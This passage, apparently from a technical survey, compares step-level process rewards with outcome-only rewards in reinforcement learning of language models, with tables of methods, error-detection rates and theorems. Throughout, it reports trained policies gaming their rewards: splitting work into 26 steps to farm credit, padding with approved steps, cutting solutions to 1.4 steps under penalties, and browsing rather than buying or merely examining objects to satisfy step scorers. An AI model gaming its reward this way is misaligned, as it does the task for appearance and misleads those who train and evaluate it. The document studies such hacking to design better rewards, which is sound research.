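| Outcome only | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Cliff, $\lambda = 0$ | +0.68 | −0.32 | −1.32 |
| Cliff, $\lambda = 1$ | +0.21 | +0.21 | −1.79 |
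| VPPO | +0.31 | −0.19 | −0.69 |
| VPPO, group of C and D only | – | +0.11 | −0.39 |

VPPO limits reward hacking in several ways. A failed solution can earn 0.5 only once, however many approved steps it has, and a correct solution always earns more. A step that scores 0.99 gets the same credit as one that scores 0.81, so the policy can't increase its reward by raising the scores of steps that already pass. If the PRM finds no error in a failed solution, the whole solution gets a return of 0.

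The policy still exploited the reward by splitting its work into many small steps, so that it could confine an error to one of them and move the surrounding text into the rewarded opening. On one algebra problem, it wrote 26 numbered steps. The researchers responded by withholding reward from the end of each correct opening, over a stretch as long as the question. A policy trained this way solved the same problem in four steps, and average accuracy rose from 34.4 to 35.4 per cent. The change does not address padding that the PRM marks as correct, so D's padding still gets +0.11 in a group that contains only C and D.

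VPPO also depends on finding the first error accurately. On 1,700 failed solutions from ProcessBench, the PRM located it exactly in 63.2 per cent of cases, too early in 25.0 per cent and too late in 7.3 per cent. In the rest, it found no error. Only late detection rewards wrong steps. Late detection was slightly more common, at 9.3 per cent, when the PRM was compared with GPT-o1's judgements on 300 solutions from training.

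The researchers trained three Qwen3 models and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks. The table includes GRPO without division by the standard deviation, which is the fairer baseline because VPPO also omits this division.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without division | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

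VPPO gains 1.0 to 1.5 points over the fairer baseline. For the 8B model, about three quarters of that gain comes from one small competition set, HMMT February 2025. VPPO also increased the share of AIME problems that the models solved at least once in 128 attempts, by 2.5 to 6.6 points over standard GRPO. This fits the paper's argument that protecting correct openings preserves alternative approaches.

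One ablation, which comes close to testing the sign itself, raised every negative advantage in a correct opening to zero. This improved the instruction-tuned model's result by 0.8 points, and the table's figure for that model includes the change. The two base models' results fell by 0.7 and 0.8 points, so both did better when training could penalise correct steps. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.9 lowered the 4B base model's accuracy to 33.0 per cent, below standard GRPO.

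### When every sample fails

The objection is strongest when a group contains no correct answer. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that nearly 45 per cent of groups of 16 answers were entirely wrong early in training, and about 35 per cent were at the end. Sign-preserving rules that only reweight the outcome advantage provide no training signal from these groups.

A fixed penalty restores a signal. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary correct solution when it computes the group's average and standard deviation, which gives each of eight failures an advantage of −0.33. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every failure −1 instead. With $p$ as the chance of success, $q = 1-p$ and $G$ solutions per group, its expected update from all-wrong groups is

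$$q^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

This update raises the chance of success on average, but it is weak on hard problems because $\nabla_\theta p$ is proportional to $p$. It also gives C's good steps the same penalty as its mistake.

Graded penalties can rank failed solutions without rewarding any of them. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoRPO* that a failed solution should never get a positive advantage when correctness is objective. Their method subtracts from each reward either the group average or a minimum standard for correctness, whichever is higher. Suppose a group consists of two failed solutions with rewards of −0.2 and −0.8. GRPO subtracts the average of −0.5, giving them advantages of +0.3 and −0.3, so it reinforces the better one. With a minimum standard of 0, their advantages are −0.2 and −0.8, which keeps the gap of 0.6 but reinforces neither. The same idea can also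 apply to steps, for example by giving C's steps −0.1, −0.1 and −0.8.

In a simple model, relative credit of this kind loses nothing. Suppose the policy has ten equally likely options for the next step, only one of them right, and training multiplies each option's weight by $e^{A}$, where $A$ is its advantage. Giving the right step +0.5 raises its probability from 10 to 15.5 per cent, and so does giving each of the nine wrong steps −0.5 instead.

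*Save the Good Prefix* gives a theorem in favour of rewarding correct openings, but the theorem is compatible with this result. In its model, a solution consists of $H$ choices between two steps, and only one sequence is correct. Ignoring logarithms, learning from outcomes takes at least about $2^H/H$ samples, while rewarding correct openings takes about $H$. But penalising only the first wrong choice also avoids the exponential growth, because lowering the probability of one of two options raises the probability of the other. The advantage comes from locating the error, whether the credit is positive or negative. The model also leaves out padding, that is, correct steps that lead nowhere.

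In real training, a policy can write far more than ten next steps, and a group samples only a few of them. Penalising those few may move probability to other wrong steps, whereas positive credit raises the probability of a step that the PRM has already approved. Models can also hack penalties. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) reports that a model trained with a fixed penalty on failed steps shortened its solutions to 1.4 steps on average.

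Results from the two first-error methods don't show which approach works better for all-wrong groups. Han and colleagues skip these groups, so the groups didn't contribute to their gains. VPPO learns from all-wrong groups, but its results don't separate their effect from that of the rest of training.

### Flawed steps behind right answers

Sign consistency has the opposite problem in correct solutions, where it can't give a wrong step negative credit. Han and colleagues give the example of a solution that counts the three-digit numbers with an odd number of even digits. In two of its four cases, it allows five even choices for the first digit, although zero is impossible there, and it undercounts the other two. Its counts are 125, 100, 100 and 125 instead of 100, 125, 125 and 100. Both sets add up to 450, so the answer check accepts the solution. The solution's own check gives 400, but its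 final answer is still 450.

Estimates of how often correct answers rest on incorrect reasoning vary widely. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports one case among 50 correct answers inspected. On GSM8K, ProcessBench's annotators found a rate of 3.5 per cent, while *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports 44 to 63 per cent for three small models.

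The study of small models counts reasoning as flawed when its score falls below 0.8, which is a much looser criterion than a human marking a step as wrong. The ProcessBench figures are better evidence for mathematics, and they rise steeply as the problems get harder.

The answer format can also affect how often a right answer comes with wrong reasoning. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) examined outputs in which the answer, the reasoning or both were wrong. On one set of true-or-false questions, about 96 per cent of Gemma's faulty outputs had a right answer but wrong reasoning.

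Training can discourage a flawed step even if the reward rule never penalises it in correct solutions. If the step leads to the right answer only 10 per cent of the time, outcome advantages of +1 and −1 average −0.8. The problem arises when a shortcut succeeds more often than sound reasoning. On a true-or-false question, guessing succeeds half the time, so a policy whose reasoning succeeds only 40 per cent of the time learns to guess. Sign-consistent rewards can reduce the credit for each lucky guess but can't make it negative.

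VPPO has the same blind spot because it applies the PRM only to failed solutions. Extending first-error penalties to correct solutions would risk penalising sound steps, since the PRM flagged an error too early in a quarter of the failed ProcessBench solutions and could make similar mistakes in correct ones. In practice, a policy can reliably produce approved steps in failed solutions, but not lucky answers to questions that are hard to guess.

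### What would separate the two views

Giving positive credit to correct steps in failed solutions makes most sense when the policy rarely succeeds and the PRM locates errors accurately or too early. When a fair share of samples succeed, outcome rewards already favour good steps on average, so it can be enough to penalise those steps less in failed solutions. If the PRM tends to locate errors too late, positive credit rewards mistaken steps.

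The case for sign consistency is weaker when the outcome check is unreliable. *TRUER* (2026) describes training that uses the majority answer as the reference. In its example, 18 of 32 solutions share a wrong answer and 10 have the correct one. GRPO then gives each solution in the wrong majority an advantage of +0.88 and each correct solution −1.13. A sign-preserving rule has to penalise every step of the 10 correct solutions, even steps that the PRM scores highly.

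The existing experiments don't isolate the effect of the credit's sign. Raising $\lambda$ in Cliff or $\alpha$ in VPPO makes the opening's credit more positive, but it also widens the gap between the opening and the mistake. A better experiment would hold that gap at 1 and compare three pairs of values for failed solutions, the first for the opening and the second from the mistake onward: −0.5 and −1.5, 0 and −1, and +0.5 and −0.5. Correct solutions would get +1 in all three settings. The runs should use the same error detector, include groups in which every answer is wrong, and report results separately for problems that the policy often, sometimes and almost never solves.

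If positive credit is valuable in itself, the last setting should do best on problems the policy almost never solves. If relative credit is enough, all three should perform about equally on those problems. Repeating the runs with a detector that places errors a few steps late would show how much detector error each setting can withstand. The researchers should also record how often the policy gives no final answer. If every step of an unfinished solution receives the same credit as the opening, answering increases expected credit only when the chance of being right exceeds 40 per cent in the first setting, 50 per cent in the second and 67 per cent in the last.

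## Whether step rewards improve on outcome rewards alone

Step rewards cost more than an answer check because developers have to train or rent a scorer and run it on every solution. To justify that cost, step rewards need to produce higher accuracy in a matched comparison, measured on problems that neither run trained on. The two runs start from the same policy and use the same training problems and compute, but only one uses step rewards.

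In one small-scale comparison, Lightman and colleagues used their largest PRM instead of humans to label solutions, and varied the training data from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. With every amount of data, a model trained on step labels picked better answers from 500 candidates than models trained on outcomes. Selection experiments like this one don't train a policy on the scores, so they provide little evidence about whether step rewards improve on outcome rewards alone when a policy learns from them.

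### DeepSeek's verdict

The best-known case against PRMs is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons:

- Steps are hard to define in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra compute and complicates training.

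DeepSeek concluded that PRMs are good at reranking answers and guiding search, but that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small relative to the computation they added. It noted that this result does not prove the approach can't work.

The paper does not support its verdict with accuracy figures from a matched pair of runs. Its claim that hacking is inevitable cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose reward models scored whole responses rather than steps. Most of the repairs covered in earlier sections appeared after the paper. The objection about defining steps is weaker for agents, because each turn is a natural step.

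DeepSeek's stronger evidence comes from a model trained without a PRM. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained only on rule-based checks of the answer and its format, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024 over 10,400 training steps. Outcome rewards can therefore produce large gains, although this run can't show whether step rewards would have added to them.

### A theorem about outcome supervision

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* whether outcome rewards are harder to learn from in principle than step rewards. They consider a fixed dataset of $n$ trajectories, each with $H$ steps, collected by a policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$. The data include the reward of every step under process supervision, but only the sum of those rewards under outcome supervision.

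Their method recovers step rewards from the sums. It fits a reward function $\hat r$ by least squares, so that the predicted step rewards of each trajectory add up to its recorded total. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the fitted rewards, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. An algorithm designed for step rewards can then use the fitted rewards. Outcome supervision therefore needs no more data than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in $H$.

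The result depends on the coverage coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$, the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state to how often $\pi_{\text{off}}$ does. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and the options in the data were chosen with equal probability. If the state is only the step number, a policy that always picks the first option makes each of its choices twice as often as they appear in the data, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. But it produces its full trajectory $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as often. The theorem improves on a simpler analysis, which would depend on this larger ratio.

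For a language model, though, the state is all the text so far, so the last state and action identify the whole solution, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is also 1,024. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this when they discuss models that treat each token as an action. The bound still holds for written reasoning, but it can require an exponential amount of data. It therefore doesn't contradict the theorem in *Save the Good Prefix*, where rewarding correct openings avoids exponential growth. In that theorem's model, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is $2^H$ under random data, and the policy also collects new samples as it learns.

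The theorem covers only fixed datasets, and the paper leaves online training to future work. Polynomial factors can also be large in practice. To keep the error bound constant, $n$ must grow in proportion to $H^3$, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the required data by eight.

The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the same step rewards that process supervision reveals, so it only compares learning from the total with learning from its parts. A PRM trained on human labels, or a judge model trained on other data, supplies information that the outcomes don't contain, and the theorem doesn't cover the value of that information.

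*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an estimated advantage of about $n/\ln n$ for process supervision over outcome supervision when training verifiers on chains of $n$ steps. This means 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100. The ratio is polynomial, so both results can be true, but a sevenfold saving would still greatly reduce labelling costs.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that rewarding each step by its advantage under any fixed policy leaves the best policy unchanged, because the total differs from the true return only by a constant. They show that rewarding each step by the chance of success after it can lead to a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward. This fits Setlur and colleagues' finding that a policy rewarded for a strong prover's success rate learned only to rephrase the question.

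### Reported gains in accuracy

The table collects results from earlier sections that compare a policy trained with process rewards to a baseline that used only outcome rewards. Gains are in percentage points. Most are averages over each study's own benchmarks, so the rows are not comparable.

| Method | Base model | Baseline | Gain | Runs per method, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip and Delta | six models, 1.5B or 7B | correctness reward | +0.4 to +1.8 (sampled) | – |
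| PURE, 10% answer checks | Qwen2.5-7B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 1.5B | answer checks | +3.8; +5.0, +2.7 | – |
| SHAPE | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B; DeepScaleR-1.5B; Qwen3-4B | GRPO | +2.6; +3.8; +3.1 | – |
| Historical watermark | 3B models | GRPO | +2.2 to +11.0 (text) | 1 |
| PAPO | Qwen2.5-3B, 7B, 14B; Qwen3-4B; SmolLM3-3B | GRPO or DAPO | +3.1 to +5.3 | 3 |
| VeriGate | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Dr. GRPO | +1.2 | – |
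| PROF | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 7B; Llama-3.2-3B | GRPO | +2.4, +1.8; +0.3 | – |
| Principle Process Reward | Qwen2.5-3B, 7B | best outcome-only method | +4.8, +1.9 | – |
| VPPO | Qwen3-4B-Base, 8B-Base; Qwen3-4B | GRPO without division | +1.4, +1.0; +1.5 | – |
| Rule-based checks | Qwen3.5-4B | GRPO | +2.5 (HotpotQA) | – |

Nearly all the gains are positive, and most are between 1 and 5 points. This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because each row comes from researchers presenting their own method, and changing the baseline can make as large a difference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in reward checks, describes a study of noisy rewards in which restoring ratio clipping, a standard part of PPO and GRPO, raised the baseline's score by about 6 points.

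Compute is rarely equal either. PROF samples twice as many solutions as its baseline, and PURE also needs human step labels.

Several rows also don't test step-level credit. PAPO grades whole solutions, and the watermark method spreads its reward evenly over the reasoning.

### Gains in speed

Some of the strongest results are about how fast a policy learns. Training with process advantage verifiers took about a sixth as many samples as training with outcome rewards, and PURE matched the answer-check run on MATH-500 in about 30 per cent as many training steps. Such savings are valuable even if both runs end at the same accuracy. Theory would also predict them from a signal that works mainly as a baseline, as exact potential-based shaping does.

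In a short experiment, faster learning can look like a higher ceiling on performance. PURE's stable runs lasted a little over 200 training steps, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400. If the outcome-only run is still improving when the researchers stop, the gap might close later. PAPO gives better evidence of a higher ceiling because its outcome-only run with Qwen2.5-7B had peaked well below PAPO's best result and begun to decline.

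### Small models, Qwen and random rewards

Most of the policies in the table have 8 billion parameters or fewer. DeepSeek found early on that reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain on AIME for models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and it recommended larger models for such research. Later small models clearly improve with reinforcement learning. However, small policies fail more often and so have more to gain from step rewards, which means the benefit could shrink as policies get stronger.

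The reliance on Qwen models is a more serious problem. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that some of them improve even when the reward is random. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or nothing.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the effect on MATH-500 and attributed it largely to test problems that had leaked into Qwen's training data. It also found that Qwen's base models do much worse with the official chat template, so a low starting score can make the gains from training look larger than they are. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead attributed the gains to clipping, which under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are. Its authors believe that their training data doesn't overlap with Qwen's.

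Clipping can restrict unlikely tokens more than likely ones. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.1 to more than 0.12 in one update, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Random rewards can therefore reinforce what the model already tends to write.

The effect isn't unique to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two checkpoints of OLMo-2 the same stored solutions and the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, even though the checkpoints were only 5 billion training tokens apart after almost 4 trillion. So the effect of random rewards depends on what the model has already learned.

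Gains from random rewards cast the most doubt on comparisons with an untrained model. PURE's PRM-only run, which used no answer checks, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score over five benchmarks by 9.8 points. The random-reward gain was larger, though it was measured on MATH-500 alone. Comparisons with an outcome-only run are safer because whatever causes the random-reward gains can raise the scores of both runs.

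Qwen's tolerance of bad rewards still limits how far the results generalise. If a check accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 when the researchers flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions ($J = 0.2$), against 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30 per cent. A noisy PRM that looks harmless on Qwen may therefore ruin another model. PROF's experiments fit this pattern, since blending PRM scores into the reward lowered the Qwen models' results by 2 to 3 points and the Llama model's by 8.

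### Step credit from a general decision model

The largest recent gains come from agents. In November 2026, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, took step credit from Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They did not train it. For each step of an episode, they asked whether the step had made progress towards completing the task. With $p_{i,k}$ as the answer for step $k$ of episode $i$, the credit is

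$$c_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\ 0.1)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. They multiply this credit by a fixed weight and add it to the usual advantage.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on WebShop and on ALFWorld's household tasks, which allow up to 50 steps. They tested GRPO and two other methods, GiGPO and GraphGPO, which use only outcomes to assign credit to each step, by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. The table shows success rates without and with the decision model.

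| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3, 90.0 | 63.7, 92.9 | 59.1, 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3, 91.3 | 86.6, 93.5 | 66.1, 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6, 94.0 | 88.3, 93.6 | 73.8, 75.9 |

The ALFWorld comparison with GRPO is unusually strong for this literature. It averages three runs per method, and the gain appears in all three. The 95 per cent interval for the gain in new rooms is 23.4 to 35.1 points, which reflects variation between games, not between training runs. Runs with the decision model also took less time than the GRPO runs on the same games, because episodes ended sooner, and scoring cost less than 20 dollars per run.

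Learning was also faster with the decision model, which reached 80 per cent success during training at iteration 70, compared with iteration 120 for GiGPO. GRPO did not reach that level in 150 iterations. In the first ALFWorld iteration, every attempt failed in 9 of the 16 groups, so outcomes could not distinguish better attempts from worse ones on those tasks.

Without any step scorer, GiGPO beats GRPO by 20.0 points in familiar rooms, most of the 23.7 points that the decision model adds. Much of the apparent benefit of process rewards is therefore available from outcome rewards, given an algorithm that assigns them to steps. This roughly fits the theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie. The theorem's coverage condition is more realistic in household tasks, where different attempts often pass through the same state, than in mathematics, where almost every partial solution is unique.

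The WebShop result is less secure. The standard evaluation shares most of its shopping goals with training. On goals the policy had never trained on, success rose from 69.2 to 77.0 per cent, with one run for each method. That is a gain of 7.8 points, compared with 13.1 on the standard evaluation.

On WebShop, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so its purchases scored only 0.08 on average and its searches 0.46, against an overall mean of 0.20. Comparing every step with that mean taught the agent to browse rather than buy. In a pilot, purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 episodes within three iterations. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as one purchase with another, and by lowering the weight on the credit from 1 to 0.3.

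A control run shows that the source of the credit matters. In this run, a rule gave 1 to every step that was valid, had an effect and was not a repeat. At iteration 60, the success rate in familiar rooms was 11.4 per cent, compared with 37.1 per cent for GRPO and 72.1 per cent for the decision model. The agent had learned to look around and examine things, which satisfied the rule. Each figure comes from one run.

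The experiment doesn't separate the effect of step-level credit from that of outside knowledge. The decision model's training data are unknown, and the question describes useful behaviour, such as opening places that the agent hasn't searched. The model also receives the episode's outcome, although on ALFWorld this explained only 7 per cent of the variation in its scores, while the kind of step explained 39 per cent. Having the same model grade each episode as a whole would show how much the step-level detail contributes.

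### Which comparisons survive

The most informative experiments keep the scorer and change only whether its credit applies to steps or to whole solutions. There are few of them:

| Study | Policy | Gain from locating credit at steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff, mathematics | Qwen3-4B | +3.3 |
| SCOPE-RL, DAPO-Math | Qwen3-8B | +2.4 |
| DRACO, changing criteria | Qwen3.6-27B | +3.2, +2.2, +0.7 |
| DRACO, fixed criteria | Qwen3.6-27B | +0.8, −1.1, −0.7 |

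The DRACO figures are for AppWorld's normal tasks, its challenge tasks and τ-bench. All the policies are Qwen models, and Cliff showed no such benefit on coding problems with Phi-4-mini. The results are evidence that step-level credit gives a modest gain when the scorer can link its judgement to particular steps.

PAPO's gains are also credible, but they are not evidence for step-level credit. Its control with random grades rules out the explanation that any extra signal helps, and the method improved SmolLM3-3B, a non-Qwen model.

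There is still little evidence from larger models. DRACO's 27-billion-parameter policy is the largest in these training experiments, and it worked on long tasks in simulated apps. DRACO's complete method beat training on verified outcomes by 5.3, 1.6 and 2.8 points on the same three tests. DeepSeek reached its negative verdict while developing a 671-billion-parameter model, but there is no figure from a matched comparison at that scale to check it against. As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice is to hide the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning, so they cannot score its steps.
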